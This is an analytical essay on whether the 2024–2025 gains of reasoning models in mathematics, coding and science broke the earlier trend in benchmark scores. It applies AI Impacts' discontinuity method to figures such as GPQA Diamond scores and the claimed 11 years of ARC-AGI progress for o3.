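# Did reasoning models break the trend? The 2024–2025 gains in mathematics, coding and science measured against earlier progress

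## What changed in 2024 and what counts as a break in a trend

Developers train a large language model on an enormous body of writing to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. A reasoning model is a language model also trained, largely by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the first widely available one, o1-preview, in September 2024, and over the following year reasoning models made large gains on tests of mathematics, programming and science. Language models had already been improving on such tests for years, so these gains count as a break in the trend only if they were large compared with what the earlier trend would have produced.

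### How reasoning models differ from earlier ones

Before 2024, developers improved language models mainly by using more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more text and more computation in training. They had also tried asking models to show their working, with mixed results. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) reported that the models of that time were less accurate when they wrote out a solution first than when they answered at once. Larger models reversed that result. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) list two forerunners of o1. One is prompted chain of thought, from 2022, in which the user's request leads the model to reason in steps. The other is majority voting, in which the model writes many solutions and the most common answer is chosen. Voting alone raised the MATH score of Minerva, a Google model,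 from 33.6% to 50.3%, though the benefit levelled off before 100 solutions.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1's chain of reasoning. According to its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change approach when one was failing. Accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to work on each answer.

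OpenAI has not published its full training method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described a comparable one for its model R1-Zero. The model attempts each training question 16 times, a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the better-than-average ones more likely. As training continues, the answers become both longer and more accurate.

*o1 a technical primer*, an essay on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), describes the change as a new way to turn computation into performance. The older scaling laws described how more computation in training improves a model's predictions, while o1 showed how more computation at the moment of answering improves its decisions. Reasoning models therefore use more computation per answer than their predecessors did, so comparing their scores with earlier ones does not compare models using equal computation.

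This kind of training works best where a program can check the answer. Mathematics and programming are convenient to test for the same reason, so gains on those tests need not extend to work that can't be marked automatically. The line between reasoning models and other models is also blurred. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, uses the split to stand for several changes that arrived within the same few months: more computation per answer, heavier use of reinforcement learning, and the written reasoning itself. We could not tell from a break in late 2024 which of these changes caused it.

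### The releases

OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller, cheaper version, o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI (2024) said it was restarting its model numbering at 1 to mark "a new level of AI capability", but acknowledged that its older model GPT-4o would be more capable in many common cases for the time being. The full o1 followed on 5 December, the date on its system card, a safety report issued with the model (OpenAI, 2024). On 20 December the company announced o3, skipping the name o2. Goldman (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’* that only safety researchers could apply to use it.

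OpenAI made o3 generally available on 16 April 2025. It reported a roughly tenfold increase in both training computation and reasoning at answer time (OpenAI, 2025). GPT-5 replaced the separate product line on 7 August 2025. *Introducing GPT‑5* (OpenAI, 2025) describes it as a system made of a fast model, a deeper reasoning model and a router that chooses between them.

| Model | First published scores | Public release |
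|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 |
| o1 | 12 September 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
| o3 | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 |

The choice between the two date columns affects how fast progress appears. OpenAI published scores for o1 twelve weeks before most people could use it, and for o3 almost four months before. Plotting o3 in December gives a steeper curve than plotting it in April. Some early scores also came from unfinished models. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports contest results from an early checkpoint of o3, a version saved partway through its development.

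Other developers soon released similar models. By the day OpenAI announced o3, the programmer Willison (2024) had listed examples from the Chinese company Alibaba (its Qwen family), DeepSeek and Google.

### The tests

A benchmark is a set of problems with a fixed rule for marking them.

**MATH** contains 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 5,000 of them reserved for testing. In one problem, Tom has six marbles, three of them yellow and indistinguishable and the others red, green and blue, and the model must work out how many different pairs he can choose. The answer is seven. A program checks only the model's final answer against the official one, not the working.

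**AIME**, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a yearly 15-problem exam for the strongest high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so marking is trivial and lucky guesses are rare. Hendrycks and colleagues included problems from old AIME exams in the MATH benchmark and put them in the hardest of its five difficulty levels.

**FrontierMath** consists of several hundred original problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians and has kept almost entirely unpublished. A problem may take a specialist hours or days to solve. Each has one definite answer, often a very large number, that a program can check, and partial solutions receive no credit.

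**SWE-bench** tests whether a model can repair real software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from 2,294 problems in 12 popular open-source Python projects. The model receives a user's report of a fault or missing feature, averaging 195 words, and the whole codebase, averaging 438,000 lines. It must produce a patch (a set of edits), which succeeds only if the project's own tests that used to fail now pass and the others still do. The score is the percentage of problems resolved. Most published figures for 2024 and 2025 come from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people had checked.

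**Codeforces** is a website that holds live programming contests. For each problem, contestants submit a program that must give correct output on every test case within set limits on time and memory. The site rates contestants on their results against each other, much as chess players are rated. OpenAI estimated its models' ratings by simulating past contests, mostly from 2024, in the site's harder division.

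**GPQA Diamond** consists of 198 doctoral-level, four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Specialists wrote them so that people outside the field would usually get them wrong even with a search engine. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly.

### Why steadiness matters

People who study the risks of AI disagree about how much warning the world will get before systems acquire dangerous abilities. Some expect progress to be continuous, though perhaps very fast. Most technologies improve that way, because many groups work on many small parts and a product that lacks one part is usually only a little worse. Weaker versions of a dangerous system would then appear first, and laboratories and governments could study them and prepare. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), is the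 best-known defender of this view.

Others expect jumps in progress. Some inventions do nothing until all their pieces are in place, as with the nuclear chain reaction, and sometimes a single idea produces most of the improvement. Such jumps are hard to predict from past measurements. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that AI would jump in this way once a system could improve its own design.

Mathematics test scores cannot settle the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano. A year's worth of progress arriving early is far smaller than the leap Yudkowsky had in mind, and Christiano's view allows for growth to speed up. The case is still useful because a new training method arrived on a known date in a field that already had years of scores. If one such method can put models well ahead of the earlier trend, forecasts that extend a smooth line should have wider margins of error.

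### Continued trend, level jump, slope change

A break in the trend would show on a graph of scores against date, with a straight line drawn through the scores from before September 2024 and extended forward. If the trend continued, the reasoning models' scores lie close to the extended line, some a little above it and some a little below. After a level jump, the scores step up and then run parallel to the line, so the new models stay ahead of the old trend by a fixed amount. After a slope change, the scores leave the line at an angle, and the gap widens every year.

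In symbols, let the old trend be y = a + bt, where y is the score, t the date and b the yearly gain. After a break at date T, the scores follow

y = a + bt + J + s(t − T),

where J is the height of the jump and s the addition to the yearly gain. A continued trend has J = 0 and s = 0. A pure level jump has only J, a pure slope change only s, and nothing prevents a new method from producing both. Epoch AI allows for that by fitting one line to reasoning models and a separate one to the rest.

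Suppose scores on a benchmark had been rising by 10 points a year. A one-time jump of 10 points puts models one year ahead of the old trend, and they stay one year ahead. If the annual rate doubles instead, the lead is 5 points after six months, 10 after a year and 30 after three years. The scores are the same in both cases after one year, so telling them apart takes several releases spread over time, which nobody had in the last weeks of 2024.

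The ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, called o3 a "step-function increase in AI capabilities", as quoted by Goldman, meaning a sudden jump. Noam Brown of OpenAI made a claim about the rate of progress, writing that there was every reason to expect the trajectory from o1 to o3 to continue. A month earlier, much of the field had been wondering whether progress was slowing.

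The estimated rate of earlier progress depends on the choice of baseline period, the stretch of earlier data used to calculate it. That rate is also used to convert a gain into years of earlier progress. The earlier trend may also have been curved. If progress was already accelerating before o1, a straight line will show a break even if the same curve simply continued. Epoch AI therefore compares eight trend shapes, including steadily accelerating curves, by how well each predicts scores left out of the fit.

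### Terms for reading a score

The points on such a graph usually form a **frontier series**, which shows the best score any model had achieved up to each date. A new model enters the series only if it beats every earlier one, so the series doesn't show how typical or cheap models perform.

A benchmark is **saturated** when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. By September 2024, OpenAI considered MATH saturated and turned to AIME instead. A saturated benchmark can hide a break in the trend, because a model that already scores 95% can gain at most five points, however much it improves.

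The **ceiling** is the highest score that a perfect solver could get. It can be below 100% because of **label noise**, meaning errors in the official answers or in the wording of the questions. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect solver will score about 95%. Faulty tests also lower the ceiling in programming benchmarks. The original SWE-bench sometimes marked correct repairs as failures, which was one reason for making the Verified subset. Human scores are a poor guide to the ceiling. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 out of 20 on a sample from MATH and lost both marks to arithmetic slips.

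Scores also have a lower limit, the **guessing floor**, which is the score that random answers would earn (25% on a four-option test). Epoch AI corrects scores on one of its benchmarks for both limits by computing (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor). With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes (60 − 25) / (95 − 25), or half of the range in which scores can reflect skill.

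**Contamination** is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. It can create a false trend, since newer models train on newer text, which may include more of the answers. The MATH problems have been on public websites for years, and the fixes required in SWE-bench are on GitHub, where the projects keep their code. OpenAI based its Codeforces estimates only on contests held after its training data ended, and also searched that data for the problems.

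Finally, a score measures a model together with its **scaffold**, the software around it that supplies tools, files and repeated attempts. OpenAI had not trained o1-preview to run code or edit files, so for SWE-bench Verified it used an open-source scaffold called Agentless and gave every model five tries to produce a patch. Extra attempts can raise a score substantially. On the 2024 AIME papers, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem and 93% when a separately trained scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts.

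## How a gain is converted into years of earlier progress

A gain of 20 points on one benchmark can be more surprising than a gain of 40 on another if scores on the first had barely moved for years. Dividing each gain by the speed of earlier progress on the same benchmark converts both into years, which makes them easier to compare. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, worked out a careful version of this calculation. It wanted to know how often other technologies had jumped ahead of their trends, as a guide to whether AI would. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020) covers ships, bridges, explosives, chess programs and many other technologies.

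### The calculation

The first step in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* is to choose a metric. For the cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, one could measure the cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of ginning it or the number of injuries. A new machine might greatly change one of these and hardly affect another. The group avoided metrics contrived to show a jump. Its example was weekly seltzer deliveries from a particular grocery store to one researcher's street, around the time her household discovered that the store was the cheapest.

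The researchers then record the best known value at each date, which gives a frontier series, and decide what shape the earlier points follow. This is nearly always either a straight line, which rises by the same amount each year, or an exponential curve, which rises by the same percentage. They calculate the earlier rate as the average rate between the first and last points of the relevant period, rather than fitting a line through all the points.

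Let y₀ be the first score in that stretch, at date t₀, and y₁ the last, at date t₁. A new score y₂ arrives at date t₂. The earlier rate is

r = (y₁ − y₀) / (t₁ − t₀),

and the new score is ahead of the trend by

D = (y₂ − y₁) / r − (t₂ − t₁) years.

For an exponential trend, the logarithm of y replaces y throughout. From here on, "years of progress" means D, which has the elapsed time subtracted.

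In AI Impacts' example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and it took five, so the development is 95 years ahead. Because the method subtracts the elapsed time, a long pause followed by a catch-up doesn't count as a jump. If nothing happens for a century and then all the progress expected in that century arrives at once, the development is zero years ahead.

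Suppose the last earlier score lies exactly on the old trend line, with yearly gain b, and a break at date T adds a level jump J and an extra yearly gain s. The formula then gives

D = (J + s(t₂ − T)) / b.

A large J and a large s can produce the same D, so one new score isn't enough to distinguish a level jump from a slope change.

### Thresholds and the test for robustness

AI Impacts reports a discontinuity when D is more than ten years. It calls the discontinuity moderate up to 100 years and large from there on, so the 95-year example is moderate. It does not calculate D for a point with fewer than two points before it, because there is no earlier rate to compare it with.

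A trend can be extrapolated from just two points, but the result deserves little confidence. When earlier data are sparse or noisy, a new point may miss the extrapolated line because the line was a poor guess. A researcher therefore judged by eye, without a statistical test, whether each discontinuity lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. The group called those that did "robust".

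The group also has a rule for deciding when to start a new, faster trend. After one discontinuity, it keeps extrapolating at the old rate. If a second follows directly, it starts a new trend at the third point. This is sensible for predicting the next point, but it can hide a slope change from someone who looks only at D. A model released in 2025 could be far above the 2023 trend and show no discontinuity, because the baseline would already include the faster growth.

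AI Impacts' ten-year threshold suits technologies with long records, but many AI benchmarks are less than five years old, and a lead of two years would matter a great deal to anyone planning around AI progress. Test scores also stop at 100%, unlike ship sizes or explosive yields. If models score 80% on a test and have been gaining 10 points a year, a perfect score the next year would be only one year ahead of the trend, since 20/10 − 1 = 1. No model could reach the threshold on that test. Combined measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates one score per model from many benchmarks, partly avoid this problem.

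### What the historical trends showed

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends had at least one discontinuity equal to ten or more years of earlier progress, and 15 had at least one equal to a century or more. AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities in total but judged only 20 of them robust. Ten events produced a discontinuity that was both robust and large.

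Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in energy released per unit weight of explosive. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was about 2,000 years ahead in the speed of sending a short message across the ocean. By contrast, penicillin caused no discontinuity of ten years or more in American deaths from syphilis, and the ratings of the best chess programs had none between 1984 and 2018.

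The researchers deliberately chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so they treat these frequencies as a loose upper bound. Even in that sample, an average of only 1.4% of new data points were large and robust discontinuities. A claim that a single AI release was a century ahead of its trend therefore warrants considerable initial doubt. Smaller leads were more common, though many came from trends too irregular to extrapolate with confidence.

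Several jumps also coincided with a lasting change in the rate of progress. In 1987 a new material raised the highest known temperature for superconductivity (conducting electricity without resistance) by 140 years' worth of progress at the previous rate. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7. The Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, was only 19 years ahead of the trend when it broke the airspeed record in 1956, but the record then rose by 129 miles per hour a year, up from 16. So even a clear jump doesn't show whether the old rate will return.

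The result sometimes depended on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was around 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But warship sizes had followed something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity as it approaches a fixed date. Measured against that curve, the ship was 11 or 13 years ahead.

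### One set of scores on four scales

The same problem arises with benchmark scores. Suppose the best model scored 20% on a hypothetical benchmark in January 2022, 30% in January 2024 and 75% in January 2025. The table applies the formula to these scores on four scales, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Scale | Earlier gain per year | Gain in 2024 | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the score | ln(30/20) / 2 = 0.203 | ln(75/30) = 0.916 | 0.916 / 0.203 − 1 = 3.5 |
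| Logit | (−0.847 + 1.386) / 2 = 0.270 | 1.099 + 0.847 = 1.946 | 1.946 / 0.270 − 1 = 6.2 |
| Percentage points | (30 − 20) / 2 = 5 | 75 − 30 = 45 | 45 / 5 − 1 = 8.0 |
| Log of the error rate | ln(80/70) / 2 = 0.0668 | ln(70/25) = 1.030 | 1.030 / 0.0668 − 1 = 14.4 |

Measuring gains in percentage points means treating every point as equally hard to gain. A rise from 5% to 10% counts the same as one from 50% to 55% or from 90% to 95%.

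**The log of the score**, ln p, treats equal multiplications as equal progress, so going from 5% to 10% counts the same as going from 40% to 80%. A steady upward trend on this scale speeds up when plotted in percentage points, and it can't continue forever because it would eventually pass 100%.

**The log of the error rate** is ln(1 − p), and it falls as performance improves. Each halving of the errors counts the same, so going from 60% to 80% correct counts the same as going from 98% to 99%. A steady trend on this scale slows down in percentage points as it nears 100%. Early gains count for little, so the slow rise from 20% to 30% makes the later gain look very large by comparison.

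**The logit** is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. In the table, 20% becomes −1.386, 30% becomes −0.847 and 75% becomes 1.099. The scale stretches both ends, so a rise from 5% to 10% is the same size on this scale as a rise from 90% to 95% or from 50% to about 68%. A steady rise on the logit scale is an S-shaped curve in percentage points, slow at first, fastest at 50% and slow again near 100%.

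The four scales give similar forecasts for 2024. Extending the earlier trend by one year gives 34.5% on the log of the error rate, 35% in percentage points, 35.9% on the logit and 36.7% on the log of the score. The actual score of 75% was about 40 points above all four. The scales differ much more on when the earlier trend would have reached 75%, from mid-2028 on the log of the score to mid-2039 on the log of the error rate. Most of the difference in years of progress therefore comes from extending the trend past 2024, when models had already exceeded it.

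The number of years a gain represents can depend on the scale used to measure it. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest for labelling photographs, mislabelled 16.4% of images, while every entry in the two previous years had mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* put it three years ahead of the earlier trend on the raw error rate, four on the log of the error rate and six on its reciprocal (1 divided by the error rate). AI Impacts doubted that the raw error rate would fall in a straight line, since cutting it from 50% to 49% is presumably easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. But with only two earlier years of results, the data did not favour any of the three scales.

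### Jumps that the marking creates

A benchmark can turn steady improvement into an apparent jump before anyone chooses a scale. Many tests mark an answer as simply right or wrong, however close the model came. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the reported score as the probability that some underlying quantity exceeds a threshold:

A = P(Z > τ).

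Here Z is the quality of the model's work on a task, and τ is the minimum quality the grader accepts. If Z rises slowly across many similar tasks, it may cross τ on a large share of them at about the same time.

A simple example shows how the choice of scale affects the number of years. Suppose every problem on a test has ten steps, one wrong step spoils the answer, and mistakes occur independently. A model that gets each step right 75% of the time solves 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, of the problems. If accuracy per step then rises by five percentage points a year, the yearly test scores are 5.6%, 10.7%, 19.7%, 34.9% and 59.9%. The last gain is 25 points, against an average of 9.7 a year over the previous three years, so the last model appears to be 1.6 years ahead of the trend even though accuracy per step rose at a constant rate. On the logit scale, the apparent lead shrinks to 0.4 years. On a log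 scale, it disappears and the model is 0.1 years behind, because the log of the score is ten times the log of the accuracy per step.

Pass-or-fail marking matters in mathematics and programming, where one mistake can ruin a long solution. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that it had produced many of the sudden abilities reported in larger models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, says this argument explains some of those cases but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures, including the errors on individual examples during a single training run. A jump in a pass-or-fail score is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of a sudden gain in ability, but the jump sometimes remains when performance is measured on a continuous scale.

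### The claim that o3 made "11 years" of progress

When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, AI News, a newsletter that condenses online discussion of AI, ran the headline *o3 solves AIME, GPQA, Codeforces, makes 11 years of progress in ARC-AGI* (2024). The 11-year figure refers to ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of input and output grids, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid.

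*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. OpenAI's o1 scored 25% to 32%, depending on how long it reasoned, according to the chart that Willison described from the launch. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. AI News called the 87.5% score "about 11 years worth of progress on the GPT3->4o scaling curve". It did not show how it calculated this figure, and the summary on its website repeats the figure without a calculation.

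A straight line from GPT-3 to GPT-4o rises 5 points in four years, or 1.25 points a year. At that rate, the 82.5-point gain from GPT-4o's 5% to o3's 87.5% equals 66 years of progress. Measured from o1's best score of 32%, the gain is 55.5 points, or 44 years. Subtracting the time that passed between the models lowers each figure by less than a year, so neither is close to 11 years.

Two other calculations come close. One divides the 55.5 points between o1 and o3 by the 5 points gained from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, which gives 11.1, but this treats four years of progress as one. It is easier to defend if the baseline starts with GPT-4, released in March 2023, which ARC Prize says scored near 0. Nearly all of the 5 points then came in little more than a year, but the baseline no longer starts with GPT-3.

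The gain can also be converted on the logit scale, but GPT-3's score of zero has no finite logit, so we have to invent a score for it. If we assume 1%, the earlier rate is 0.413 logits a year, and going from 5% to 87.5% at that rate would take 11.9 years. Assuming 2% gives about 21 years, and assuming 0.1% gives about 5. The result depends heavily on which score we choose, even though all three would mean that GPT-3 solved almost nothing, so the logit calculation is of very little use here.

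The straight-line estimate is also sensitive to small changes in score, because the earlier rate is so close to zero. If GPT-4o had scored 4%, one fewer puzzle in a set of 100, the estimate would rise from 66 years to more than 83.

The GPT models were also well behind the best systems on this test. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduces the benchmark's successor, gives a winning score of 20% in the 2020 contest and a record of around 34% by early 2024. That is about 3.5 points a year. A contest entry then reached 55.5% in late 2024, shortly before o3. At the older rate, getting from that entry's score to o3's high score would have taken about nine years. Including the entry in the baseline more than doubles the earlier rate and cuts the lead to roughly four years. Both figures are rough, partly because the contests used a different hidden set of puzzles. The record also understates what was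 possible, since *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the report on that year's contest, says simple brute-force search could already have reached 49% in 2020.

Finally, OpenAI never released the model that scored 87.5%, a preview of o3 that it had trained on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) found that the released o3, a different model, scored 41% on its low reasoning setting and 53% on medium. On the high setting, it left too many puzzles unanswered for a reliable score.

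On this benchmark, o3 almost certainly broke the trend of the GPT series, since a gain of more than 70 points followed one of 5. But the GPT scores are too flat and too short a baseline for 11 years, or any such number, to be a meaningful measure of how far ahead o3 was.

### The baseline and scales for later comparisons

For the benchmarks that follow, the earlier rate comes from frontier points dated before January 2024. This cutoff keeps the first reasoning models out of the baseline, and fixing the date prevents anyone from choosing a baseline period that makes a particular gain look large or small. However, newer benchmarks have few points from before 2024, sometimes too few to calculate a rate.

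Results appear in both percentage points and logits. On either scale, a gain is the same size whether one counts right answers or wrong ones. A 45-point rise in the score is a 45-point fall in the error rate, and swapping right for wrong only reverses the sign of a logit. Plain logarithms give different results for successes and failures, so the gain on the invented benchmark came out at 3.5 years of earlier progress when counted by successes and 14.4 when counted by failures. Where an early model scored zero, only percentage points can be used.

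Some early points, labeled as reruns, come from testing an old model on a benchmark created after the model's release. Reruns fill gaps in the record, but a modern prompt or scaffold can raise an old model's score, and nobody could have used the result to forecast at the time. Benchmark designers also tend to choose problems that existing models can't solve. This keeps early scores low and the earlier rate of progress small, so later gains look like more years of progress.

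## Scores on graduate-level science questions and their ceiling

OpenAI claimed that o1 was the first model to outscore people with doctorates on GPQA Diamond, a science test. The test is less useful as evidence of a break in the trend, because almost no scores on it date from before 2024. A few of its 198 official answers are also probably wrong, so a model that answered every question correctly would probably score below 100%.

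### How experts wrote and checked the questions

David Rein and colleagues published GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), the larger collection that includes the Diamond questions, in November 2023. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA*, an open-source program for running the test, includes an example question about two quantum states that last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The solver must choose an energy difference large enough to tell them apart. By the uncertainty principle, the shorter-lived state has an energy spread of roughly 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and only one option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger.

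A specialist wrote each question, and a second expert in the same field answered it. The writer could then revise it before a third expert tried it. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the field, with unrestricted access to the web, spent over 30 minutes on each question on average and got 34% right, only nine points above guessing.

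For the Diamond set, Rein and colleagues kept questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. They also included some questions that one expert missed through a clear mistake. This rule removes many bad questions, but two experts can still reach the official answer for a wrong reason.

### What people score

The checking experts agreed with the official answer 65% of the time. In about a quarter of the disagreements, the expert later recognised their own mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74% (65 + 35/4 ≈ 74). Both figures are for the whole collection of questions, although the 65% often appears beside Diamond scores, as on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. The same experts' score on Diamond would mean little, because their answers determined which questions went into it.

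OpenAI recruited a new group of experts with doctorates to take Diamond in 2024. They scored just under 70%, against 78% for o1, according to a news report that Human Progress quotes. OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of experts, the time they had or whether they answered only questions in their own fields. OpenAI cautions in it that o1 is not more capable than a PhD "in all respects".

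The new experts missed about 30% of questions that earlier experts had mostly answered correctly. Most of those misses probably come from gaps in knowledge, since specialists in the same field can know different things. An expert score of 70% therefore does not establish the ceiling.

### The frontier series

Epoch AI tests many models under the same conditions, but it began publishing these results only in November 2024 (Epoch AI, 2024). The table therefore combines its figures with those of developers and other testers. For o1, the table gives the date OpenAI first published the model's score.

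| Model | Date | Developer's own score | Score from another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | – | 28.1% (listed by Anthropic) |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | – | 39% (at GPQA's release) |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 50.4% | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50.6% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 59.4% | – |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 73.3% | – |
| o1 | September 2024 | 77.3% | – |
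| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 65% | 55% (Epoch AI) |
| o3, as announced | December 2024 | 87.7% | – |
| o3, as released | April 2025 | 83.3% | – |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 87.5% | 87% (Epoch AI) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85.7% | 84.5% (Epoch AI) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | – | 95.5% (Vals AI) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 96% | – |

Developers' reported scores are mostly close to independent ones. Epoch AI compared the two for the best model it had tested from each of eight companies and found no statistically significant difference. Epoch's standard errors were 2 to 3 points, however, so it could not have detected exaggerations smaller than roughly 4 to 6 points.

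Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not among those eight models. Epoch AI measured its score at 55% over 16 runs, ten points below Anthropic's figure, and attributed the gap to different test settings. The gap is more than half as large as the jump from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1.

Settings can matter even more. In *The Metanym Game* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro at first got only 82 of the 198 questions right, or 41%. A limit on answer length had cut off many responses, and 103 contained no readable answer. The model got 86% of the other 95 right. Formatting also explains why some weak models score below the guessing floor. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% in Epoch's runs because it often didn't answer in the required format.

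The gain from GPT-4o to o1 varied by subject. In OpenAI's tests, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics, from 40.2% to 64.7% in chemistry and from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology. Diamond has 86 physics questions, 93 chemistry questions and only 19 biology questions, so physics accounted for 14.5 of the 26.7 points gained overall and biology for less than one. In biology, o1 answered only one or two more questions correctly. The overall gain is mainly evidence about physics and chemistry problems, many of which require a long calculation.

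Taking the majority vote of 64 answers per question raised GPT-4o's score from 50.6% to 56.1%, still 21 points below o1's score with a single answer per question.

### Too few scores from before 2024

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came out before GPQA existed, so their scores come from later tests. They are also the only models in the table from before January 2024, the baseline cutoff. Anthropic's comparison table of March 2024 lists 28.1% for GPT-3.5 and 35.7% for GPT-4. The GPT-4 score is a little below the 39% in the series, probably because the prompt was different.

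If both scores are taken from Anthropic's table, the gain is 7.6 points in three and a half months, or about 27 points a year. Extending that line to September 2024 gives 76%, which is between the scores of o1-preview and o1, so there was no break from this baseline.

However, treating GPT-4's score as the record until the end of 2023 cuts the earlier rate to 7 points a year and puts o1 more than five years ahead of the earlier trend. The strict cutoff is useless here because the same two scores support either answer, depending on whether the baseline ends when GPT-4 came out or nine months later.

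A longer baseline has to include models from the first half of 2024. This departs from the cutoff but still excludes reasoning models. The baseline can run from GPT-4's 39% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 59.4%, the highest score before o1-preview. It can also end at GPT-4o's 50.6%, which has the advantage that OpenAI tested both GPT-4o and o1 itself.

### The gains in years

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the last earlier model, the rate was 20.4 points in 1.27 years, or 16.1 points a year. OpenAI published o1's score 0.23 years later, so its lead was

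D = (77.3 − 59.4) / 16.1 − 0.23 = 0.9 years.

With GPT-4o as the last earlier model, the rate falls to 9.9 points a year and the lead rises to 2.4 years.

Correcting for the 25% guessing floor does not change the ratio of any gain to the earlier rate when both are measured in percentage points. The correction replaces each score p with (p − 25)/75, which turns GPT-4's 39% into 18.7% and o1's 77.3% into 69.7%. This makes every gain a third larger, including the gains used to calculate the earlier rate, so the increase cancels out in the ratio.

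The correction for guessing does matter on the logit scale, where it replaces ln(p/(100 − p)) with ln((p − 25)/(100 − p)). GPT-4 scored only 14 points above guessing, so the correction increases the measured gain from GPT-4 to the next models. This raises the earlier rate of progress and puts the reasoning models fewer years ahead of the earlier trend.

| Model | Last earlier model | Percentage points, with or without correction | Logit, uncorrected | Logit, corrected |
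|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| o1 | GPT-4o | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| o3, as announced | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| o3, as announced | GPT-4o | 3.1 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| o3, as released | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| o3, as released | GPT-4o | 2.4 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

All the entries are positive, so the reasoning models were ahead of the 2023–2024 trend in every version of the calculation. The size of the lead depends mostly on which earlier model ends the baseline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the natural choice for a frontier series, but Epoch's lower score for its successor suggests that Anthropic's test settings were favourable. If the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet would also have scored about ten points lower under Epoch's conditions, it was level with GPT-4o, and the larger leads are more accurate.

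Some scientists had noticed little improvement before o1. In the report that Human Progress quotes, Andrew White, a chemist at the nonprofit FutureHouse, described general disappointment with chatbots' scientific usefulness in the year and a half after GPT-4 and said that o1 had changed this. Scores on GPQA Diamond had risen by 11 to 20 points over that period, so either these gains were of little use in scientific work or users had not noticed them.

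### Errors in the answer key

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct check of the answers. Its 20 validators, 17 of them with doctorates in relevant fields, went through all 198 questions with worked solutions. The researchers marked seven questions (3.5%) as unreliable because the validators disagreed with the original authors. For several of the seven, one of GPQA's own checkers had also expressed doubt.

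They made small wording changes to seven questions and altered the answer options in 19 cases, but neither number is a count of errors. Most of the changes to the options served the project's separate aim of writing persuasive false solutions, and others fixed typos or made the text easier to read.

The validators saw the official solution before they judged it, and people who have just read a plausible argument for an answer may accept that answer too easily. They also withheld judgement on three of the 191 solutions that the project kept. The figure of seven is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

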